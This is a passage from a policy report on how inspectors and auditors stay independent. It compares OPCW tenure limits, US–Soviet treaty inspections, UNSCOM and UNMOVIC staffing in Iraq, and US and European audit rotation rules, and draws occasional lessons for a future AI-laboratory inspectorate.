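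The pandemic made the limit more disruptive, because the seven years kept running while inspections stopped. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 322 over the next three years, less than half the usual number. By the end of 2022, an inspector who had joined at the start of 2020 had used three of their seven years with little chance to learn the job. As a result, the OPCW expected too few junior inspectors to be ready for promotion when the team leaders left. Rockwood and colleagues' argument that safeguards inspectors learn mostly through practice seems to apply here too.

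Replacing inspectors who leave takes time and money. Eleven new inspectors joined in September 2024 and took a mandatory 12-week course, about half as long as the IAEA's. The inspector training unit ran or coordinated 54 courses that year on subjects such as explosives, chemical analysis and confidentiality rules. According to CBW Events, the limit has also made it harder to keep people with certain skills.

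Experience with real chemical weapons is the hardest kind to replace. The last declared stockpile is gone, so under the ordinary limit every inspector who watched a stockpile being destroyed will have left by the middle of 2030, unless the OPCW extends their contracts or rehires them. Some practical work remains, including 20 inspections in 2024 of old munitions and weapons abandoned on another country's territory, most of them left by Japan in China. But in October 2024 OPCW staff had to hold a field exercise with the United States to practise verification work they had not done for more than ten years. They may soon need these skills in Syria. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW began planning to establish the full extent of the country's chemical weapons programme.

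The OPCW tries to keep some of this knowledge by holding sessions with departing inspectors and storing the results in a digital archive. Inspectors also train with toxic chemicals at sites in Slovakia and Serbia.

In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the Director-General told member states that the limit made it difficult to maintain the right mix of technical specialities. It also affected succession planning, inspector training and readiness for unusual missions, he said, such as challenge inspections, in which one state demands a short-notice inspection of another. No state has ever requested one, so inspectors know them only from exercises. The Director-General said that rehiring had a "noticeable positive impact", mainly because returning inspectors had passed on what they knew.

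He offered no measurements to support that judgement, and the exceptions give him more freedom over whom to employ. The states' behaviour is better evidence that the limit causes real problems, since they support the limit but have still renewed permission to rehire inspectors four times. However, nobody has shown that less experienced teams find fewer violations.

### Independence at private chemical plants

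Industry inspections made up 200 of the OPCW's 229 inspections in 2024. The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and other substances with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Inspectors also visit plants that make other organic chemicals. In 2024 they inspected 39% of Schedule 1 facilities, 18% of Schedule 2 plant sites and about 3% of the other sites.

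These low rates limit familiarity more than the seven-year rule does. At the 2024 rates, inspectors would typically visit a Schedule 1 facility between two and three times in seven years, a Schedule 2 site once or twice, and most other plants not at all. In the invented example in Section 1, silence benefited an inspector only if they expected at least three more dealings. At the average plant, even an inspector who went on every visit would expect fewer than that. Contact with governments lasts longer, because inspectors may return to a country many times and meet the same officials.

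States can refuse named inspectors, as they can in nuclear safeguards, but the Convention's Verification Annex makes refusal harder. The OPCW sends each state a list of proposed inspectors, and the state accepts everyone on it whom it does not reject in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, a state can block an inspector by not replying. Most states with safeguards have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access, and under Article 11 of its model text a state that does not reply within three months is treated as having accepted the inspector. Under the chemical weapons rules, a state may later object to an inspector it has accepted, without giving a reason, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state may not have anyone removed from the team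 for that visit, even though it may be most tempted to do so then, when it knows who is coming and where they are going. States must also accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them, and the Director-General can take persistent refusals to the Executive Council.

Visas are another obstacle, and a tenure limit makes it worse because each new recruit may need them. States are supposed to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. By the end of May 2025, 75% of states had done so, had promised to, or required no visa from inspectors with United Nations travel documents. Another 15% had issued visas valid for a year or less, and 10% had not replied or had sent incomplete information.

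The limits on access protect companies' trade secrets. For Schedule 2 sites, the Annex requires at least 48 hours' notice and limits the inspection to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 sites and plants making other organic chemicals, it requires 120 hours' notice and limits the inspection to 24 hours. The inspectors and the state can agree to extend either time limit. Inspectors concentrate on the declared plant. Elsewhere on the site, the state can use managed access, for example by covering equipment or removing sensitive papers from view. Anyone designing an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW would have to decide how much of this to copy, since these protections can also hide violations.

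Inspectors took samples for analysis in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024. They recorded no unresolved doubts about compliance, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 cases they recommended that the inspected state add information to its declarations. These figures suggest that inspectors mostly find faults in paperwork, but they don't show what longer visits or more sampling would have found.

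The OPCW's regulations bar former staff, including inspectors, from revealing confidential information or using what they learned for private gain. Serving staff may not tell any outside state, company or person what they know about a member state. The OPCW's annual report for 2024 lists one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party", because that country asked for its name to be protected.

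The regulations also require staff to get the Director-General's approval before accepting a gift or payment from outside, and bar them from holding a financial interest in a business that their position would allow them to favour. Staff must promptly report any attempt by a government or company to influence them. But the article on staff duties contains no cooling-off period. An inspector could visit a company's plant in the last year of a contract and work for that company the following year, as long as they kept what they had learned secret. The seven-year limit makes this gap more important because it forces nearly every inspector to look for another job.

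Departing staff may have felt less pressure to find a new job quickly because they left with savings. For years the OPCW ran a provident fund instead of a conventional pension. According to one of its vacancy notices, the OPCW paid in twice as much as the employee did, so that people leaving would have "the capital necessary to move on to new challenges". It later arranged to join the United Nations pension fund from January 2025.

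## Inspectors who answer to governments: the US–Soviet treaties and Iraq

The IAEA and the OPCW employ their own inspectors and forbid them to take instructions from governments. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals, they instead sent their own officials to inspect each other's missile sites. In Iraq after 1991, the United Nations created an international inspectorate but staffed it mostly with experts lent and paid by governments.

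### Lists, escorts and immunity

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to International Information Programs, an office of the US State Department, the United States destroyed 846 missiles under the treaty and the Soviet side destroyed 1,846. Each side proposed its own citizens as inspectors. It submitted separate lists of up to 200 names each for short-visit inspectors, resident monitors and aircrew.

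The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, dealt with long-range weapons. Its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed each side 400 inspectors for short visits and 300 monitors for permanent posts. The other side had 20 days to object to a name. It could refuse an inspector only if that person faced criminal charges on its territory, or if it had convicted or expelled them. It could refuse any monitor it found unacceptable, and the INF Treaty had the same rule for resident inspectors. Monitors were probably easier to refuse because they might live beside a missile plant for months and have more chances to spy. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, by contrast, a state can refuse any inspector without giving a reason.

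The sending government decided how long its inspectors served. Under START I, it could change its list once every 21 days and add as many as 30 inspectors each time, so it could replace all 400 in about nine months.

For many START I inspections, the inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice and named its team. It named the site between four and 48 hours after the team was due to land. By the time the host learned which site would be inspected, it could no longer pick the inspectors to suit that site.

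Escorts from the host country accompanied INF inspectors and largely controlled their movements. The inspectors could split up only into groups of two or more. An inspector and an escort signed each measurement. The escorts took any photographs, using the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a copy. These shared records made it harder for inspectors to invent a violation and for the host to deny one.

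Both treaties gave inspectors much of the legal protection that diplomats enjoy, including immunity from criminal prosecution and from seizure of their papers. In return, inspectors had to obey local law and could not do business for personal profit in the host country.

### Living beside a missile plant

The INF Treaty also allowed each side to keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. American inspectors lived at Votkinsk in Russia, where the Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20 missiles, and Soviet inspectors lived at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made the Pershing II. According to The Moscow Times (2012), the American mission lasted 13 years.

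The inspectors watched the plant's exits but did not search the plant itself. Before any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile reached the main gate, the host had to declare it. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle leaving the plant, and those too small or too light to hold a banned missile could then go. If the host declared that a vehicle carried a larger, permitted missile, the inspectors could use imaging equipment to see inside its container. Up to eight times a year, they could also have a container opened and look inside. A permitted missile could have one stage that looked like part of a banned missile, so the inspectors measured the stages.

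Each month the team leader gave the escorts a factual report of the vehicles declared and the measurements taken, and the host could add comments. The inspecting government paid for its resident team's food, lodging, transport and medical care, but the host covered these costs for short visits. Resident inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant only for leisure and with the escorts' permission, and the host could have escorts go with them.

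### Why the host worried about spies

An inspector from a rival state has little to gain by protecting the host. The inspector's own government pays the salary, decides on promotion and wants to know about any violation. A Soviet missile plant could not realistically offer an American officer a future job. In the favour calculation from Section 1, *b* is small because the host has little it can safely offer, and *c* is high because an inspector who hides a violation risks prosecution at home for helping an adversary.

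Familiarity could still develop over months at the same gate, but it had limited room to affect the work at Votkinsk because inspectors mostly compared weights and lengths with fixed limits. The measurements also stayed on file as individual inspectors came and went during the 13 years.

Party-on-party inspection is more open to bias by governments. A government may overlook a violation to save a treaty it values, or exaggerate one to justify leaving a treaty it dislikes. Replacing individual inspectors would not prevent either. Other countries also have to rely on information from two governments with a stake in the outcome, although joint records limit disputes about what the inspectors saw.

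The host's main worry is espionage. INF inspectors could not disclose what they learned without their own government's permission, which kept Soviet secrets from the public but not from the American government. The host therefore had to control what inspectors could see. Its escorts examined all the inspectors' equipment on arrival and could impound anything unrelated to the inspection. Stored equipment was kept behind a lock that neither side could open alone. During short visits, inspectors could normally look at a missile only from the outside. The United States and China would face the same problem if they inspected each other's AI laboratories, and software is much easier to copy than a missile.

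### How New START inspections ended

New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, it allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two sides carried out 328 before the inspections stopped.

In March 2020 the United States and Russia suspended inspections because of the pandemic, after each had conducted only two that year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, they began discussing a restart in mid-2021 but could not agree on terms. In August 2022 Russia barred inspections of its facilities, saying that its own inspectors had trouble getting access to American sites. The United States concluded that Russia was violating the treaty.

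Russia suspended its participation altogether in February 2023, and Vladimir Putin said it could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites. Russia also stopped sending the data and notifications the treaty required. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that it could not certify Russia's compliance or give details of how many strategic weapons Russia had. Inspections had still not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026).

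The treaty's rules on inspector lists and objections did not help, because the dispute was not about any individual inspector. Reciprocity had kept the system going while both sides wanted access, but once one side decided that access was unequal or unwise, the other could not force it to allow inspections. An international inspectorate might have lost access too, as the IAEA did in Iran.

No replacement is in sight. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the presidents gave no timetable.

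### How common each kind of inspector is

*Who Watches* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements dating from 1959 to 2015. It identifies who carried out each one: another party to the agreement, a body the agreement created, or an existing outside body. The table combines the last two as "an institution". Its figures for multilateral agreements come from the paper's percentages.

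| Who inspects | Two-party agreements | Multilateral agreements | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another party | 58 | 20 | 78 |
| An institution | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Total | 61 | 38 | 99 |

Party-on-party inspection is thus the usual arrangement between two states, and it accounts for just over half the mechanisms even in larger agreements. Institutions carry out nine of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms (69%), but only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors tend to have access to wider areas, while party-on-party inspectors get a closer look at particular items.

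They conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when states are adversaries. That is plausible, since an accusation from a neutral body is harder to dismiss. But the pattern may also exist because large treaties are more likely both to create an institution and to provide for challenge inspections. With only 13 cases, a few treaties could produce most of the difference. The data also cover only what agreements provide for, which may differ from what happens. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, provides for challenge inspections that have never been used.

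The analysis came from a short online research sprint in April 2026, and Uppsala University published it as a brief summary with charts. Its count is useful, but its policy advice goes further than the data allow. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin by overseeing AI laboratories directly while preparing for an international inspectorate. A government that inspects a company in its own country has legal power over it and may also want it to succeed. The United States had no legal power over a Soviet missile plant and did not want it to succeed, so we can learn little about how a national regulator would behave from treaty parties' inspections of each other.

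### Experts on loan in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq did so, and assigned the nuclear inspections to the IAEA.

The new commission depended on donations. According to a United Nations oral history interview, it asked governments for cash, equipment and people. Britain gave computers, Germany helicopter support, France gas masks and protective suits, and the United States laboratory equipment. Governments also chose and paid the professional staff. The UN itself paid only support staff, such as accountants, travel clerks and secretaries.

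Secondment gave UNSCOM specialists it would have struggled to hire. People who can recognise a part from a banned missile often learned how in a government weapons programme, and few would leave a secure job for a temporary UN post. But these specialists would usually go back to working for the government that had lent them.

According to an analysis from the Washington Institute, an American research organisation, UNSCOM concluded that Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had decided in 1991 to hide some of his weapons programmes. It then focused less on suspected weapons sites and more on how Iraq was hiding things. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it also relied on governments for secret information, which its experts analysed themselves.

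This approach made inspection harder to separate from espionage. Iraq's main security services, including the Special Republican Guard, both concealed weapons and protected Saddam. An inspector's knowledge of how they moved documents around Baghdad would also be useful to a government hoping to overthrow him.

### Two eavesdropping operations

Iraq had long accused some inspectors of spying, and by the second half of 1998 UNSCOM also faced accusations of American interference in its work. That December, UNSCOM withdrew its staff from Iraq just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back. More detailed reports of spying appeared within weeks.

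On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's efforts against Iraqi concealment for its own purposes. The operation, code-named Shake the Tree, used commercial scanners to pick up the short-range radio messages Iraqi officials used to direct the hiding of weapons. UNSCOM's leaders knew about it. American officials admitted that their government had received intelligence from the inspectors but, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), called it a by-product of the inspectors' work. They denied that the operation was part of an effort to overthrow Saddam. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, told the Post's Barton Gellman that he had never approved help for any country's unilateral purposes.

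On 2 March Gellman (1999) described a second operation, which American officials had hidden from both Butler and his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built and maintained the system were intelligence operatives. According to Gellman, they hid antennas in the relay stations and placed some of them near important Iraqi military communications links. The antennas could intercept microwave messages between commanders and forces in the field, which had little to do with banned weapons.

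UNSCOM's director of operations, the US Air Force colonel James Moore, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge because the engineer told UNSCOM so little about his work. The US government eventually recalled Moore. Whatever its reason, it could both supply the technicians and remove a manager who was asking about them.

Much of Gellman's account rests on documents and officials he does not name, and Ekeus did not believe it. Ekeus argued that Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and would have noticed extra equipment. Butler privately said that if the report was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the White House and the State Department would not comment directly. Officials had earlier denied placing American agents on UN teams, but by March their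 spokesmen would no longer repeat that denial to Gellman. This change makes his account more credible but does not confirm it.

The American officials had considered the danger to arms control. They told Gellman that they thought discovery unlikely and that the conflict with Iraq justified the risk. They had also wanted their own source because they did not know how long UNSCOM would last.

Site rotation would not have prevented either operation. The technicians needed only occasional maintenance visits to install the hidden equipment, and UNSCOM's leaders had accepted Shake the Tree. Even honest experts could pass on secrets as a routine part of their secondment. In January 1999 a senior American official insisted that everyone the government had placed on UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM, but added that the government had debriefed them afterwards. Ekeus recalled that American team leaders had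 reported directly to Washington during a 1991 inspection until he stopped them.

### What the disclosures changed

The disclosures weakened UNSCOM when it was already in serious trouble. Russia and China had called for Butler's replacement after the air strikes. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, France wanted a new inspection system that would not rely on officials lent by governments. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) described fears at the UN that the scandal would harm other disarmament work. The Arms Control Association thought the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility.

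The scandal was only one reason UNSCOM ended. Inspections had stopped before the January reports, and Butler left at the end of June. Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, blames Iraq's refusal to disarm and a growing split in the Security Council. But the spying supported Iraq's main complaint and made it hard to defend a new inspectorate staffed in the same way.

James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, argued that UNSCOM set no precedent, because Iraq had inspections imposed on it while other arms control arrangements are voluntary. The difference is real, but it makes espionage more damaging under voluntary arrangements, because states can decline to join or refuse particular inspectors, and UNSCOM's history gives them a reason to do so.

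### A United Nations payroll

In December 1999 the Security Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted for the resolution and four abstained. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's executive chairman and wrote the organisational plan that the United Nations (2000) published the following April.

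Under the plan, the UN would employ and pay most staff. Article 100 of the UN Charter would protect them from government instructions and influence, much as the IAEA Statute protects that agency's staff. Specialists could still join for particular inspections after completing UNMOVIC's training and then receiving UN contracts. Blix could accept an expert free of charge only in special circumstances and had to approve each one himself.

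The resolution called for staff from the broadest possible range of countries. UNSCOM's remaining experts could apply for posts at UNMOVIC but had to compete with other applicants. UNMOVIC's technical training covered weapons, related civilian industries, monitoring methods and safety. UNMOVIC also taught inspectors about national sensitivities and how to handle confrontations, since they would often deal with hostile officials.

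Blix continued to accept secret intelligence but restricted how it reached the inspectors. Governments could pass it only to him or to one small office, whose head would assess its usefulness and share sensitive material only with Blix and the people he named. Under the plan, the flow "must be one-way only" and limited to UNMOVIC's task. Staff could still ask a government to clarify a report or tell it what information would help. These requests reveal something about what inspectors know or suspect, so the rule could reduce but not stop the flow of information to governments.

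The plan also made UNMOVIC responsible for installing and maintaining its own equipment, even when governments helped to obtain it. This addressed the weakness Gellman's report had exposed, which was that UNSCOM had left its camera system to American technicians.

UNMOVIC also planned a form of site rotation. Resident inspectors in Baghdad would periodically return to the New York headquarters, and headquarters staff would take their places. This would interrupt inspectors' contact with Iraqi officials but, unlike the OPCW's seven-year limit, keep their knowledge within the organization. However, the same inspectors would later return to Iraq, where they could resume long relationships with officials.

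### Credibility and lost experience

UN employment removed the most obvious conflict of interest, because inspectors no longer depended on their home governments for pay. It also helped UNMOVIC answer the charge that its staff worked for Washington. The change met France's objection and followed the advice of a UN panel, which had called for "a clear United Nations identity". A government that tried to direct a UN-employed inspector would break the UN Charter, whereas a government that lends its own staff can claim an employer's interest in them.

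But a contract and a promise will not stop a trained spy. An intelligence officer can apply for a UN job, and an honest inspector may still hope to return to government work. UNMOVIC also still needed governments to suggest recruits. In November 2000 it wrote to member states again for help finding suitable people for its third training course (United Nations, 2000). A government has less control over a candidate it proposes than over an employee it pays, but it can still choose which of its experts to suggest.

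The new rules also came as the inspectorate was losing experience. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, taking with them years of knowledge of Iraqi weapons, sites and officials. Blix expected more to leave. He wanted those who remained to pass on their knowledge, but his plan did not guarantee any of them a job.

It is hard to tell how much of this loss came from the move away from secondment. Blix attributed it to the long break in inspections, and many experts had left before he wrote the plan. Ending secondment may still have made it harder to replace them. A government laboratory can lend a specialist for a few months, but that specialist may be unwilling to resign for a UN contract that could end with the next crisis. UNMOVIC kept a list of trained experts on call to reduce this problem, but their regular employers had to agree to release them.

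Iraq rejected Resolution 1284 at first and did not admit UNMOVIC until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. The inspectors left the following March, shortly before the invasion. Iraq's decision to admit them is weak evidence that it trusted the new staffing rules, since refusal might have brought war sooner. The delay gave UNMOVIC more than two years to recruit and train people.

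## Company audits: changing the partner or changing the firm

Under UNMOVIC's rules, the United Nations paid most inspectors so that governments would not. Companies, by contrast, still pay the outside firms that check their accounts each year for shareholders and lenders. If an auditor refuses to approve the accounts, the company may hire another firm. Paying auditors from a central fund would weaken this conflict of interest, and a later section describes a trial of that idea. American and European lawmakers instead left the company as the payer and limited how long an auditor may serve, what else the auditor may sell to the company, and how soon the auditor may take a job there.

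### The American rule: a new partner every five years

In 1978 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's own association, began requiring audit firms to rotate the partner in charge of a listed company's audit every seven years. Florio (2024) writes in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* that the aim was to protect independence without the high cost of changing firms. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tightened the limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

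*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, applies the Act. The lead partner and a review partner, who checks the lead partner's work, may each serve for five years in a row and must then stay off that company's audit for another five. Before the Act, a lead partner could return after two years. Years in either role count towards the same limit, so a partner cannot get more time by switching roles.

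The Act also bans audit firms from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit work and the design of financial information systems. A firm that provided these would later have to check its own work. For other services, the firm needs advance approval from the company's audit committee, a group of directors independent of management. The committee also hires the auditor and sets the fee. The company still pays, but the managers whose figures are under review no longer formally control the payment.

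A separate cooling-off period applies when auditors take jobs with a client. An audit firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. This gives the firm a reason to discourage its auditors from taking these jobs, because it would lose the client.

The Act did not require companies to change audit firms, but it ordered a study of the idea. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded that firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to improve independence and quality, as quoted by Lennox, given the cost of changing auditors and the knowledge that would be lost. The office wanted regulators to gain several years' experience with the new law before going further.

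The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to supervise audit firms, raised the idea of mandatory firm rotation again in 2011. Most of the 684 comment letters it received opposed the idea. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation, and the PCAOB dropped the project early the next year. American companies can therefore keep the same audit firm indefinitely. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *U.S. and E.U. Mandates Fail to Eliminate Ill Effect of Long Auditor Tenures* (2018), Wells Fargo had kept its auditor for 85 years when two large pension funds objected to the firm's reappointment after a scandal at the bank.

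### The European rule: a new firm after ten years, or twenty

The European Union reached the opposite conclusion after the 2008 financial crisis. It already required partners to rotate, but the European Commission argued that a new partner would still be under pressure to keep the firm's client and would be unlikely to criticise a colleague's earlier work. Regulation 537/2014, which took effect in June 2016, therefore requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm as well.

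A company can keep the same audit firm for up to ten years, though a member state can set a shorter limit. A member state can also extend the limit to 20 years if the company invites competing bids after the first ten, or to 24 years if it appoints a second firm to share the audit. The original proposal was for a six-year limit.

| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Longest term for the lead partner | Five years | Seven years |
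| Break before the partner may return | Five years | Three years |
| Longest term for the audit firm | No limit | Ten years, or up to 20 or 24 with an extension |
| Break before the firm may return | None | Four years |
| Other services to the audited company | Some banned, the rest need approval | Some banned, fees for most others capped |
| Wait before the lead partner may take a senior post there | One year, or the firm loses the audit | Two years |

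The European rule's extension for competitive bidding lets a company invite bids, reappoint its existing auditor and keep it for another decade. The auditor has to compete on price and quality, but no new firm looks at the accounts.

Several other countries have adopted firm rotation and then abandoned it. Lennox lists Austria, which kept its rule from 2001 to 2004, and Canada, which dropped its rule for banks in 1991. Spain repealed a nine-year limit in 1995, before any company had been forced to change. Singapore suspended its rule for local banks in 2008 because changing auditors would cost too much during the financial crisis. Lennox finds this reason strange, since most audit failures come to light when companies fail. The reversals are poor evidence that rotation harmed audits, because governments mostly cited cost or competition as their reason.

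### Measuring the quality of an audit

Outsiders can't observe how carefully an auditor worked, so researchers look for evidence in the accounts. One kind of evidence is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. But a restatement requires both an error and someone who finds it. If one group of auditors lets 20 errors through and half are later found, while a better group lets 10 through and all are found, both groups have 10 restatements.

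It also matters whether a researcher uses the year of the faulty accounts or the year in which the company announces the correction. The first is evidence against the auditor who approved the accounts, but the second may be evidence in favour of the auditor who found the error.

Other measures use accruals, the parts of reported profit for which no cash has yet changed hands, such as customers' unpaid bills. Managers can use accruals to move profit from one year to another. Researchers estimate what a company's accruals should have been and treat the unexplained part as a sign of manipulation. In one version, they expect working capital (roughly, customers' unpaid bills and stock minus what the company owes suppliers) to grow in line with sales. If a company had €20 million of working capital and its sales rose by 10%, they would expect €22 million. If it actually had €25 million, they would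 count the extra €3 million as abnormal. An honest company could have the same gap if it built up stock before launching a product.

Auditors' opinions are more direct evidence, but they rarely contain warnings. Among the American audits that Gipper and colleagues studied, only 1.4% warned that the company might not survive, and 2.9% reported a material weakness in its financial controls. Researchers can also measure how strongly share prices respond to reported profit, but this indicates whether investors trust the figures, not whether the figures are right. *What do we know about mandatory audit firm rotation?*, a review from the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, describes the usual measures as "somewhat artificial" and calls for better ones.

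Studies of voluntary auditor changes would be misleading even if they measured audit quality perfectly. A company with doubtful accounts is more likely to quarrel with its auditor and look for a more lenient one, and an auditor may resign from a client that seems too risky. Either way, bad accounts lead to short relationships. Most American studies of voluntary changes have found better accounts at companies with long-serving auditors, which opponents of rotation cite as evidence that experience improves audits. But the same pattern would appear if experience made no difference and troubled companies changed auditors more often.

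The problem also affects changes of partner. Gipper and colleagues found that many partners left an audit before reaching the five-year limit, and that companies were more likely to restate their accounts in the year before an early departure. The link remained when they excluded departures for retirement, promotion and other ordinary reasons. Audit firms apparently remove some partners after poor work, so a comparison that included these cases would confuse the effect of changing partners with the poor work that led to the change.

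### A new partner in the same firm

American companies did not have to name the partner in charge of their audit until 2017, which made partner rotation hard to study. Gipper and colleagues studied it using confidential PCAOB records. Their data cover 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014 and include 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them at the five-year limit.

The researchers looked for changes in each company's accounts over a partner's term. On nearly every measure, quality neither fell during the term nor improved when a new partner arrived. The exception was restatements, which companies announced more often in the two years after a change of partner. The accounts for those two years were about as likely as others to need correcting later. New partners may therefore have found some old errors without making new ones less common.

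Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020) had only public information for their study, *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), they searched 1.3 million company filings for statements that a company was changing its audit partner because of the five-year limit. Including a few from SEC correspondence, they found 171 such changes between 2003 and 2019. They then compared accounts from one and two years before each change with accounts from one and two years after.

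Kuang and colleagues found no improvement after a change of partner. They found some evidence that material misstatements, errors large enough to matter to investors, became more likely just after the change, especially if the audit firm had not had the client for long. They urge caution because the sample is small and misstatements are uncommon. Companies that volunteer the reason for a change may also be unusual. The much larger PCAOB sample does not show this rise, which may therefore be due to chance. The link with short firm tenure is at least plausible, because a new partner usually relies on colleagues who know the client, and a firm that took on the client recently has fewer such colleagues.

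Audit firms also try to soften the effects of rotation. Gipper and colleagues found that total hours rose in a new partner's first year and then declined. At large companies, the incoming partner seems to shadow the outgoing one before taking over. Shadowing preserves knowledge, as overlapping postings would in an inspectorate, but the newcomer may also pick up the predecessor's assumptions.

The lead partner also does little of the work, typically 293 hours on an audit, or 4.5% of the total. Replacing the partner would therefore probably not transform the result, although the partner has far more say over whether to approve the accounts than this share of the hours suggests.

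Studies differ on whether companies pay more after a partner changes. Gipper and colleagues found that fees fell in the first year and then rose over the partner's term. The drop was larger where audit firms competed more, which suggests that companies use the change to bargain. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* reports higher fees and later audit reports after rotation. Different samples may explain part of the difference in findings, because Gipper and colleagues studied only six large firms, while the effects in the other paper were strongest outside the four largest audit firms.

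### How long errors survive under the same firm

Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, used a study design that reduces the problem of troubled companies changing auditors. They started with companies that had made an accounting error and measured how long it lasted. They counted the auditor's tenure only up to the year the error began, so the error's duration could not affect the tenure they recorded.

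The study covers 3,465 misstatements by American companies between 2000 and 2013 and counts how many annual reports in a row contained each error. The count was zero if a company corrected an error in its quarterly figures before the annual report, which happened in 35% of cases. Errors lasted for an average of 0.92 annual reports when the audit firm had served for three years or less, and 1.49 when it had served for 11 years or more.

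Much of that gap arises because long-serving auditors tend to have larger and older clients. After adjusting for such differences, Singer and Zhang found that errors lasted about 9% less time under short-serving firms than under firms with four to ten years' service, and about 6% longer under long-serving firms. This modest effect weakened after Sarbanes-Oxley but did not disappear, so partner rotation may have solved only part of the problem.

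The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 gave Singer and Zhang a second test, since all its clients had to find a new auditor whether or not their accounts were sound. They identified 87 former Andersen clients whose accounts already contained errors that continued after the switch, and compared these errors with 868 misstatements at similar companies that kept their auditors. The errors lasted an average of 2.98 annual reports at the former Andersen clients and 3.43 at the others.

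Some Andersen clients followed their old audit team to its new employer. Singer and Zhang could not see which ones did, so they used features such as industry and complexity to estimate which were likely to have done so. The benefit was smaller among those companies, as one would expect if it came from new people looking at the accounts. The new auditors may instead have worked harder because Andersen's clients had a bad reputation after Enron. If so, the benefit should have been larger among clients of the Andersen offices involved in the best-known scandals, but the data did not clearly show this. Only 16% of the companies came from those offices, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

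The results also suggest that most of the damage is done before Europe's ten-year limit requires a change of firm. During an audit firm's first ten years, errors lasted about 2% longer with each extra year of tenure, making them about 18% longer in the tenth year than in the first. After that, Singer and Zhang found no clear further change, which does not mean that audits recover. They conclude that an American limit should be shorter than ten years.

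The study includes only companies that made errors and later corrected them, so it can't show whether long-serving auditors prevent more errors in the first place. Singer and Zhang also could not tell whether the auditor, the company or a regulator had discovered each error. Their results support the claim that a new auditor finds existing errors sooner, but they don't show whether companies with new auditors have better accounts overall.

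### Italy, where both have to change

Since 1975, Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically. For most of that time, a firm served a three-year term and could be reappointed twice, for a maximum of nine years. Researchers therefore have decades of compulsory changes to study, and these are less affected than voluntary changes by companies' own reasons for switching.

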